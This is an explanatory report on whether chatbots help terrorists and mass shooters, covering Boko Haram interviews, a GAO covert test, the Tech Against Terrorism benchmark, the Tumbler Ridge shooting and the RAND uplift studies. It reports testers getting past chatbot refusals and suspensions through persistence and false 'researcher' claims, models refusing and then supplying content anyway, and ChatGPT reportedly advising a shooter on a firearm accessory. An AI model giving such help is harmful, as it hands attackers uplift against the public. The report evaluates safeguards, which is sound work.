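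Real gains may be smaller. Tricia Bacon, who studies terrorist organisations at American University, estimates from her own judgement that they are 5% or 10% in particular activities of some groups, and perhaps 20%. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), Graig Klein, a terrorism scholar there, calls AI a "force multiplier" for abilities groups already have. Bacon is less sure about new organisations that build their methods around AI from the start.

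Al-Shabaab, the jihadist group in Somalia, seems to be adopting AI more slowly than Boko Haram, Bacon says. American air strikes have made it wary of phones and the internet, and it is already busy learning to use drones. Meanwhile, the Somali government has covered Mogadishu with AI-assisted cameras that track vehicles, which has made car bombings much harder. But Bacon worries that governments will also use such cameras against their political opponents.

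### Interest in mass-casualty weapons

Some former members said that Boko Haram had considered mass-casualty weapons. According to The Decoder, Juelich writes that the group's use of AI "remains conventional" but treats this interest as a warning about chemical and biological weapons. In the podcast, she says the leadership had apparently discussed biological weapons, which seemed out of reach. The leaders disagreed about whether to release such a weapon, but not about acquiring one, because just having it would give the group leverage. She considers chemical weapons the more realistic danger at present.

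These interviews suggest that the leaders were held back more by lack of ability than by lack of interest. Studies with volunteers cannot examine that kind of intention. The interviews are not evidence of a weapons programme, and they reveal little about whether a chatbot could provide the missing ability, because no interviewee described trying to use one for that.

### The companies' replies and Juelich's recommendations

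Juelich briefed Google and Anthropic before she published. Google told The New York Times that its experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". But an answer too vague for a beginner may be enough for an experienced bomb-maker who lacks one fact.

OpenAI said that its policies forbid terrorist activity and that it can disable accounts and work with the police, according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said that its safeguards are built to refuse requests about violence and explosives, and that "no single company can counter these threats alone". Developers also argued that safeguards have improved since 2024 and that some of the information has legitimate uses. Juelich accepts both points in part. Jumping a motorcycle is innocent, but designing explosives is not,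 and she told AFP, in an interview that eNCA published, that the safeguards should have worked in the second case. Her study did not test the latest safeguards, and the models have also become more capable, so interviews about 2024 cannot show whether a group like Boko Haram would get more or less help today.

It is easier to assess her complaint that the debate has concentrated on propaganda and catastrophe and neglected the "operational middle ground" of everyday help with fighting. Breaking Defense (2026) published a similar argument that AI companies hire staff and award grants to address CBRN threats but do relatively little about conventional ones, although explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack. If organised groups get steady small gains from chatbots, this neglect could be harmful even if no chatbot ever helps anyone make a virus.

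Juelich wants minimum safety standards for all developers, because a user whom one company turns away can go to another. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," she told the Washington Examiner. She concedes that even the best safeguards offer little security if capable open-weight models are freely available. She also supports a centre where companies and governments would share what they know. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert who has proposed such a centre, says companies see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies hold classified reports, and researchers have interviews. Matching a former commander's story to the actual chats would also address the main weakness of Juelich's evidence.

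Finally, she asks companies to test their safeguards against trained groups whose members share methods and keep trying. Safeguards that reliably stop one inexperienced user may still fail against a coached team.

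## The US government's covert test of four chatbots, and similar tests

Juelich wants AI companies to test their safeguards against people who keep trying after a refusal. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a small test of this kind in spring 2026. Its investigators covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks in the United States, and each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the investigation as the senior minority-party member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

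### How GAO ran the test

The investigators used usage statistics to identify the four most popular platforms as of April 2026. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and referred to the platforms by letter instead of name, so readers can't tell which chatbot produced which plan.

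Random assignment kept the investigators from matching each chatbot with the scenario it seemed most likely to help with. GAO's test was still not a randomised controlled trial of uplift, because everyone in it used AI.

All four plans included a method and specific targets. Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past these safeguards each time.

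The testers ran the test only once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four attempts succeeded, but if every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance could be as low as about 47%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Safeguards against bombings that failed 47% of the time would still be poor. However, the test was too small to show which platform had the best safeguards, or whether a chatbot that helped with one scenario would also have helped with the other.

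### Whether the plans would have worked

GAO checked whether the plans were viable, which many red-teaming exercises never do. Its staff asked experts which parts of the plans they could safely verify, then did so through research, site observation and interviews. ABC News reports that the staff consulted the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. GAO concluded that all four platforms had produced feasible information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

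The investigators also found mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press story, that one plan had roads in the wrong place and that in another, high walls would have made the targets hard to see. An attacker who visited the site would probably notice both errors and could adjust, but one who trusted the chatbot might fail because of them. Someone would still have to check the plans, and the 12 hours did not include that.

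A bomb expert can judge whether a described device is likely to work, but this does not show whether a beginner could make it. Nobody built anything from the plans. The test therefore mainly covered the knowledge an attack requires, and not the materials or most of the skill. Such a plan could be more useful to an attacker who already had the materials and skill than to a beginner.

The investigators also differed from most attackers. They were professionals with time to spend, and a suspended account was only a nuisance to them. A real plotter might take a suspension as a sign that the police were coming, and give up or hurry. But some plotters are more skilled with chatbots than a government auditor, and GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

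### Hours instead of weeks or months

In the online summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO states that the information "wasn't new" and that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". OpenAI had similarly replied about Las Vegas that ChatGPT's answers contained public information. GAO's claim that chatbots speed up planning is much more modest than a claim that they reveal secrets, and more believable, since people routinely use chatbots to gather and organize scattered information.

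But GAO did not time anyone doing the same work with a search engine, so although the 12 hours was measured, "weeks or months" is a judgement about how long the work would have taken without chatbots. That judgement may be right, but it may also be far too long for someone who wants only a plan as rough as the ones the chatbots produced, with roads in the wrong place. A fair comparison would give both groups the same scenario, recruit people who know equally little about it, and time each group until experts who did not know how its plan was made judged the plan good enough.

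If the saving is real, its effect on attacks depends on what else takes time. Buying materials and building a device still take as long as before, and they are probably riskier than research. A large saving in research time can therefore bring only a small gain in success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot takes 12 weeks, four of them for research, and the police have a 2% chance of discovering it in any week. The plotter goes undetected about 78% of the time. If a chatbot reduces the research to an afternoon, the plot takes about eight weeks and the figure rises to about 85%.

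Speed could matter more for people who would otherwise lose interest. If half of those who start planning give up during a tedious month of research, a tool that removes the tedium could nearly double the number who reach the next stage. Someone in a short-lived rage is also more dangerous if planning takes only a day. GAO's investigators were doing a job and had no reason to lose interest, so their test can't show how often would-be attackers do.

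### What the companies and Senator Hassan said

The four companies had a chance to reply before publication. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepted that determined testers can make a chatbot produce harmful material. It wrote that "we take the finding seriously", but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google, which makes Gemini, pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release. According to ABC News, all four told GAO that they had taken steps since the spring to improve their models and safeguards.

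Google's point applies to almost any published test, because models change faster than agencies write reports. Seven months passed between April and the release. The newer models may refuse more reliably, but they are also more capable, so any harmful answer they do give could be more useful than one given in April. Only repeating the test could show which change matters more.

Anthropic's difficulty arises because GAO redacted its results and the details of the models, to keep others from misusing them. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, but a summary may not be enough for a company to locate the conversations, work out which safeguard failed and judge how harmful the answers were. The redactions are sensible, but they mean that the public has to rely on GAO's assessment of the plans' quality.

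Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and she has said that one of its first hearings will be about AI risks and ways to improve safety. In a statement, she said that if Congress does nothing, it is "a question of when — not if" someone uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. That prediction could come true even if chatbots don't make attacks any easier, because attackers, like many other people, now use them. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, was more careful, saying that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk.

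### Ten chatbots and 18 scenarios

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a broader test of ten chatbots in 18 scenarios involving violence. They reported that the chatbots helped about 75% of the time. OpenAI objected to the method.

This test covered 180 combinations of chatbot and scenario, so it is better evidence than GAO's that the problem is common. The meaning of the 75% depends on what counts as help. An address or a map may help someone who is planning an attack, but any search engine will supply it. A chatbot that gives an address to someone who has just talked about killing people can fairly be criticised for missing a warning sign that a human would notice, but it has probably not made that person more capable.

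An average across ten products can also hide big differences. The average would be about 75% if all ten chatbots helped three-quarters of the time, or if two never helped and the other eight helped 94% of the time. In the first case the whole industry has the same unsolved problem, while in the second some developers already have safeguards that work, which the others could adopt.

### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

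Developers publish little about how their models respond to would-be terrorists. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the document that describes the model's testing, lists extremism as a category of forbidden content, and Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention it as a red-teaming scenario. Neither company defines extremism in these cards, according to GNET, and Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. The agreements under which a US government centre tests new models before release focus instead on cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, which also keeps the tracker of AI-assisted plots.

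The group launched the benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July 2026. It had listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. The testers put questions to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each answer was a reply to a single question in English, with no follow-up and no attempt to get past a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that around a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

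The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content anyway. A count based only on opening sentences would have wrongly classed those answers as refusals. Tech Against Terrorism argues that a refusal rate is not a safety rating, because one detailed answer can matter more than many vague ones. If outright refusals gave no usable help, roughly a quarter of the remaining answers gave none either. In those cases the model answered, but the content was no better than what a search would provide.

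The headline figure of 33% is an average over an unusual group of 27 models. Only four were closed models, which people can reach only through a service that the developer controls. The other 23 were open-weight, including two whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each model answered the same number of questions and all of those two models' compliant answers counted as usable, the other 25 would average about 28%. The average also gives a little-used model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. It describes the models available to an attacker better than the answers an ordinary user would get.

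Each model gave about 90 answers, which is enough to separate the best from the worst but not to rank models with similar scores. A model that gave usable help in a third of 90 answers could have a true rate between about 24% and 43%. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind, so closed models were not consistently safer than open ones. GAO's investigators nevertheless got a plan from Claude, as they did from the other three chatbots they tested. The two results are compatible, because a safeguard can stop most single questions and still fail against someone who spends hours trying to get around it.

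Refusal rates also varied by subject. The models refused around 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about subjects such as operational security (how to avoid discovery). Tech Against Terrorism suspects that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected. That is plausible, but developers may also have judged some subjects less dangerous or harder to separate from ordinary ones. Such a judgment makes sense for knives, because refusing to discuss them would protect few people, but not for chemical weapons.

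### When the user claims to be a researcher

The testers asked for the same technical content with different stated purposes. When the user announced a wish to cause harm, the models complied 17% of the time. When the user claimed to be doing research, they complied 42% of the time. (A third version gave no particular purpose.)

Tech Against Terrorism treats this gap as a structural weakness, because an attacker can easily lie. A stated purpose is indeed poor evidence of a real one, but a model that ignored purpose would have to treat everyone alike, and most people who say they are researchers, students or journalists are telling the truth. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who make the claim is an attacker. If the model treated all of them as it treats people who threaten violence, compliance would fall by 25 percentage points. The model would refuse about 2,500 more people in every 10,000,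 with only a one-in-four chance that the attacker was among them.

That trade-off might be good if the answer would have made a massacre possible, but it would be terrible if the attacker could have found the same information with a search engine ten minutes later. Compliance rates don't measure how much an attacker would gain from an answer, so a developer can't choose sensibly between these policies from those rates alone. Trusted access would avoid some of the problem for the most dangerous subjects.

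The 17% is in some ways the worse number, because refusing a user who has said that the aim is to hurt people does not risk turning away a legitimate researcher. Some of the compliance came from the two models without safeguards, but they could account for at most seven of the 17 percentage points. At least ten points came from models with their safeguards in place.

### The search-engine baseline

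Tech Against Terrorism built a test to address the objection about public information. For each question, an AI agent ran the equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person might find from public sources in a comparable time. Graders then judged how the model's answer differed from this material. For weapons questions, they also considered accuracy, because "confident nonsense" would not help anyone.

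This test improves on GAO's and on most red-teaming because it at least compares the models' answers with what an attacker could have found without them. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond this public baseline, and nine gave at least one that the group considered accurate and detailed enough to act on.

A standard of "at least one" is easy to meet when a model gets many questions. If each model answered 15 such questions and had a 5% chance of exceeding the baseline on each, more than half of the models would do so at least once, even though 95% of their answers added nothing. One good answer may be enough for an attacker, but the attacker has to recognise it, and novices often lack the knowledge that lets an expert grader tell the accurate answer from the wrong ones.

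The comparison also depends on how well the agent searched. If it missed a forum post or an old manual that a persistent person would find, the model's answer looks more useful than it is. The grades could also understate how much the model helps some people, because the baseline represents a competent searcher and a frightened teenager might find much less.

Expert graders can judge whether an answer is correct, specific and missing from the search results. Their judgement of whether it is usable is less reliable, because they have to imagine a reader who lacks their knowledge, and different experts may imagine different readers. Researchers could check how consistent the judgements are by showing the same answers to several graders without telling them which text came from a model and which from a search. The experts in the Amazon study scored plans that people had produced, so they did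 not have to guess whether a reader would understand an answer.

*Guardrails Under Test* defines uplift as the margin between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides. This measures the chatbot's answer, not how much better a person does with the chatbot's help. The person's improvement can be smaller than that margin if they misread the answer or can't get the materials, or larger if they ask more questions and the chatbot clears up whatever confused them.

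Tech Against Terrorism relies on this last possibility in its reply to sceptics. It argues that those who make the search-engine objection assume a single decisive disclosure, whereas a chatbot in a long exchange may correct misunderstandings and remove hesitations until the small effects add up. The argument is good and fits what people who catalogue real plots have found about plotters who used chatbots to refine their ideas. But the benchmark can't support it, because every conversation ended after one answer. The group plans to test longer conversations in later versions.

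Because of the same limitation, the group is too confident when it calls its figures a lower bound and says that the real risk is higher. Persistence would very likely raise the share of requests that models comply with, but that wouldn't show that the risk to the public is higher than the figures suggest, because the figures don't measure that risk. Results for the 26 uses tested, out of about 150, also don't set a minimum for the rest, on which models might do better or worse.

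### Willingness and uplift

The number of successful attacks a chatbot adds depends on how often it answers would-be attackers and how much each answer improves their chances. Tests of willingness measure only how often it answers. A hypothetical example with two chatbots, each consulted by 1,000 would-be attackers, shows how misleading that measure can be on its own.

| | Attackers who get an answer | Success with internet search | Success with the answer | Extra successes |
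|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing chatbot, ordinary information | 600 | 10% | 11% | 6 |
| Reluctant chatbot, expert guidance | 50 | 10% | 50% | 20 |

The second chatbot refuses 95% of requests and would rank near the top in any ranking by refusals, but it causes more than three times as many extra attacks. The danger could therefore grow as models become more capable, even if their refusal rate stays the same.

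Tests of willingness are much better at checking a developer's claim that dangerous knowledge is inaccessible. If a chatbot reliably refused every harmful request, its knowledge would matter little, except when users asked innocent-looking questions, such as several of Livelsberger's. GAO's test shows that in spring 2026 the makers of the four most popular chatbots could not count on refusals to stop a determined user. The safety of releasing these chatbots therefore depended at least partly on how useful their answers were to attackers, on monitoring that catches people who misuse them, and on the obstacles to an attack that no chatbot removes.

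Those obstacles can be considerable even for people who intend to cause harm. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Without knowing what they asked the model and what went wrong, it is impossible to tell whether the safeguards or the difficulty of the engineering stopped them.

In March 2026 Representative August Pfluger asked GAO to review what is known about how AI has changed the ability of terrorists and other hostile actors to operate, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026). He warned in his letter that the challenges of countering such threats "are not well understood". GAO could provide part of the answer by repeating its covert test with a second team of investigators, who would get the same two scenarios but could use only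 a search engine.

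## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: account bans and reports to the police

When refusals fail to stop a dangerous user, a chatbot's developer can still close the account or call the police. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, after she wrote about gun violence. OpenAI did not call the police. Eight months later she carried out one of the worst mass shootings in Canada's history.

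### What happened on 10 February 2026

Jesse Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and finally herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Some reports give eight deaths and others nine, depending on whether they include the shooter. The police first announced ten, because they believed that a victim airlifted to hospital had died, according to Pattison Media's *Suspect acted alone among details released about Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (2026). The official count, in the RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), is eight victims and the suspect. (The RCMP, or Royal Canadian Mounted Police, is Canada's national police force.)

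ChatGPT probably added little to her ability to carry out the shooting. She had posted videos of herself firing guns, and she may also have had human help. In October, US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy to murder, alleging that he gave her advice and money and agreed to broadcast the attack. The main evidence that ChatGPT gave her technical help is a report in the magazine Mother Jones. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine cited unnamed sources in reporting that the chatbot praised a firearm accessory she had made and later advised her on improving it. The advice could have made her more dangerous only if it was good and she followed it.

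### OpenAI's test for calling the police

OpenAI's vice-president for global policy explained the June decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

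O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible", because a dangerous user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. The old test could miss someone who spent days describing shootings but never named a school, a gun or a date. Mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases, and O'Leary said the company would report the June account if it discovered it today.

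The reviewers may have applied the old test correctly. US prosecutors say that Van Rootselaar discussed preparations with the accused man from November 2025, so there may have been no plan to find in June. But a test of imminence works badly for someone who becomes dangerous over many months, especially when the company responds with a ban. After the ban, OpenAI could not see anything more she might have written on that account, and the police did not know the account had existed.

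She opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but it found her second account only after the police released her name. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, refers to "various accounts". The failure to find the second account sooner may have mattered more than the June decision, because she could have been using it while she planned the attack.

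O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier, so it may have loosened them before the shooting. If it did, applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned might have alerted the police to the shooter's account in time.

### What Canada's ministers asked for

Solomon called OpenAI's silence "very disturbing" and summoned its safety team to Ottawa, according to The Express Tribune (2026). After the meeting on 24 February, he complained that OpenAI had offered no substantial new measures. He said Canadians expect AI companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to legislate unless the company changed quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says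 it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised the direct contacts with Canadian police that the ministers had requested, and better detection of banned users who return. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to recheck every message the company had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Altman agreed to review earlier cases under the new standard and to bring Canadian experts in mental health and law into the office that assesses threats, according to *OpenAI faces pressure after Canadian shooting, pledges safety overhaul* (2026). The recheck was probably the most useful of these requests, since a better standard won't catch people whom reviewers have already cleared unless the company rechecks their cases.

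In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and would establish crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia wanted a stronger bill (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

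### Claims that no court has tested

OpenAI has acknowledged the ban, its decision not to call the police and the second account, and Altman has apologised to the town for the company's silence. Many other details come from lawsuits. *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* (Global News) reports that OpenAI and Altman faced 37 claims by early September. British Columbia also sued later that month, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

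The RCMP knew of Van Rootselaar before the shooting. Officers had visited her home several times, partly over her mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded them to act and prevented the shooting, or they might have filed it and done nothing more. A coroner's inquest will examine AI's part in the events, how she got the weapons, and what mental health care was available, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

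Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant killed at the school, alleges that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the RCMP and that the company twice rejected the recommendation, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation. He also alleges that ChatGPT discussed firearms and mass-casualty planning with Van Rootselaar. He says the chatbot sent its last message on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". OpenAI denies that business concerns influenced the decision or that Altman took part in it, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

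OpenAI moved to dismiss the first lawsuits in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*) and filed a fuller defence in December. It argues that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient threatens a "readily identifiable person" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). It adds that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or any plaintiff. The court will hear the motion on 11 February 2027.

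OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help. These figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but they don't show how many harmful requests ChatGPT answered. So many refusals to one person are a warning sign that an automated system could easily detect. But some of the refusals may have concerned sexual content or come before the ban, so the total alone doesn't show that OpenAI missed a plan for an attack.

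The chat logs could settle some of this. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep them all sealed, but she allowed redactions of specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons. Outsiders would most need those passages to judge whether ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar any uplift.

### The Florida State University shooting

OpenAI faces a similar case in the United States over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow is suing the company, saying that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general has also opened an investigation.

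OpenAI would have more difficulty claiming that it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its staff had read the messages and discussed calling the police. In the Florida case, the company also makes a free speech defense. The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect it from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the court agrees with OpenAI, a chatbot's answers would have some of the protection that kept bomb manuals legal in the 1990s. But unlike a manual, which gives every reader the same text, a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just described a plan.

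### Why OpenAI changed its monitoring and withheld no model

After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to report more users, catch more banned users who return, and direct people in distress to local help. O'Leary did not offer to withdraw a model or delay the next one, and the requests that Canada's ministers made public included neither step.

The knowledge needed for a shooting is common. Van Rootselaar could already shoot, and a less capable chatbot would not have changed that. Withholding ChatGPT would have denied it to hundreds of millions of people and, at most, deprived a few attackers of a small advantage.

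Another reason is that dangerous questions often look like ordinary ones, as several of Livelsberger's did. Hunters ask about rifles, students ask about past school shootings, and novelists describe massacres. But someone who reads several days of messages may notice a pattern that no single question reveals. Tests of single answers, such as Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, cannot measure how well a company spots such patterns.

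For conventional attacks, then, monitoring users makes more sense than withholding models. A chatbot company can help mostly by sharing what it knows about the user, and it wastes that information if it only closes the account.

### False alarms, privacy and models that nobody watches

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate system will mostly flag other people. Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's 500 million users will commit a serious attack in the coming year. An automated system flags 40 of them and one in every 10,000 other users, or about 50,000 other people. Human reviewers then decide whom to report. Under a strict rule, they report half of the flagged attackers and 1% of the other flagged users. Under a more flexible rule, they report three-quarters of the flagged attackers and 5% of the others.

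| | Attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that concern an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 20 | 500 | 1 in 26 |
| Flexible rule | 30 | 2,500 | 1 in 84 |

Under the flexible rule, the police receive the names of ten more attackers and 2,000 more people who would not have attacked anyone. That may be justified if officers make a discreet check, but not if they arrive armed at the home of someone who is suicidal. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about referrals, which might eventually let outsiders replace these invented numbers with real ones.

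Reviewers also have limited time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A looser rule gives such a group more cases to review and could delay the urgent ones.

Hiring more reviewers would mean more strangers read private conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about privacy. They allege that outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. The legal protection for chats is also uncertain. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT.

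Privacy also matters for safety. People tell chatbots about violent or suicidal thoughts partly because they expect no consequences. If they expect a visit from the police, some will stop mentioning these thoughts, and the chatbot won't be able to direct them to help. This is a good reason to set a high bar for reporting users to the police, but it hardly justifies ignoring someone who has described shootings for days.

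Users can also switch to another service. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says Van Rootselaar complained about ChatGPT's newer updates after a series of cautious answers and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI cites this to rebut the claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. If its account is right, the stricter answers may also have driven her to a service with no record of her earlier ban. If she had run an open-weight model on her own computer, no company would have seen her messages.

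## The first comparisons with internet search: RAND and OpenAI

Unlike a shooting, a biological attack takes knowledge that few people have. In 2023 scientists and AI executives warned that chatbots might soon supply it. RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each tested this by comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet. They published their results within a week of each other in January 2024. The models they tested are long obsolete, so the scores don't measure what today's chatbots would add. But these were the first attempts at a fair comparison, and people drew opposite conclusions from them.

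### The warnings of 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which three small groups of non-scientists spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots offered suggestions for most stages of the planning and seldom refused. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identify viruses able to cause a pandemic, chatbots will make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

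The exercise was weak evidence for such a large claim. No group attempted the task without a chatbot, and the students could also search the web on their own devices, so nobody can tell what the chatbots added. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risks. Soice and colleagues called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and based their paper on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. They noticed that the chatbots had missed an important technical obstacle that a beginner would probably have missed too. They also conceded that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic.

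They nevertheless wanted outside experts to test new models before release, and companies that make DNA to screen every order. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous publications, which they estimated at under 1% of the biomedical literature, from training data. Screening DNA orders would be useful even if chatbots gave attackers no extra help, because it can stop a buyer who learned from a textbook what to order.

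Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more careful warning to a US Senate subcommittee that July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could fill in difficult steps that people cannot learn from Google or textbooks. He said current models could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that models without safeguards could fill in all of them within two to three years. He wanted Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and accepted that this might slow AI development considerably.

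Amodei's claim came closer to a claim of uplift than the MIT result did, because it concerned steps that a search engine does not cover. But he only outlined the research and offered senators a private briefing, so outside scientists could not check it. Anthropic could have published the study's design and scores, as RAND and OpenAI later did, while sensibly keeping the steps secret.

*Propaganda or Science*, an essay opposing restrictions on open-weight models, criticized this evidence. Its author followed the citations on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models are too dangerous to publish. The citations led mostly to Anthropic's statements, which the author counted as "more than zero evidence", and to the MIT exercise. The author argued that anyone who wants to ban open models because of biological weapons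 must show at least that the models provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a significant part of what stops people from making a weapon.

### RAND's teams

RAND tested the first of these points. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three play attackers and plan a biological attack. They wrote four scenarios in which the attackers had different aims and resources, such as a doomsday cult and a private military company, and gave each scenario to three teams. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot based on a large language model (LLM). RAND did not name the two chatbots, which dated from summer 2023, and called them LLM A and LLM B. The researchers assigned the teams at random and gave them seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per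 person. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to chatbots.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met to discuss their disagreements before settling on final scores. Mouton and colleagues then combined the two kinds of score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

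This formula lowers the score of a lopsided plan, because an attack fails if either half of it fails. A plan that scores 3 on both counts gets 3 overall, but one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

| Viability score | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
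| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

LLM A's teams scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and LLM B's teams scored 0.56 points lower. Together, the teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower. No plan scored close to 7, where RAND's "satisfactory" range begins.

Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. RAND's p-value for the two chatbots together was 0.64, which means that if the chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, or one in 20.

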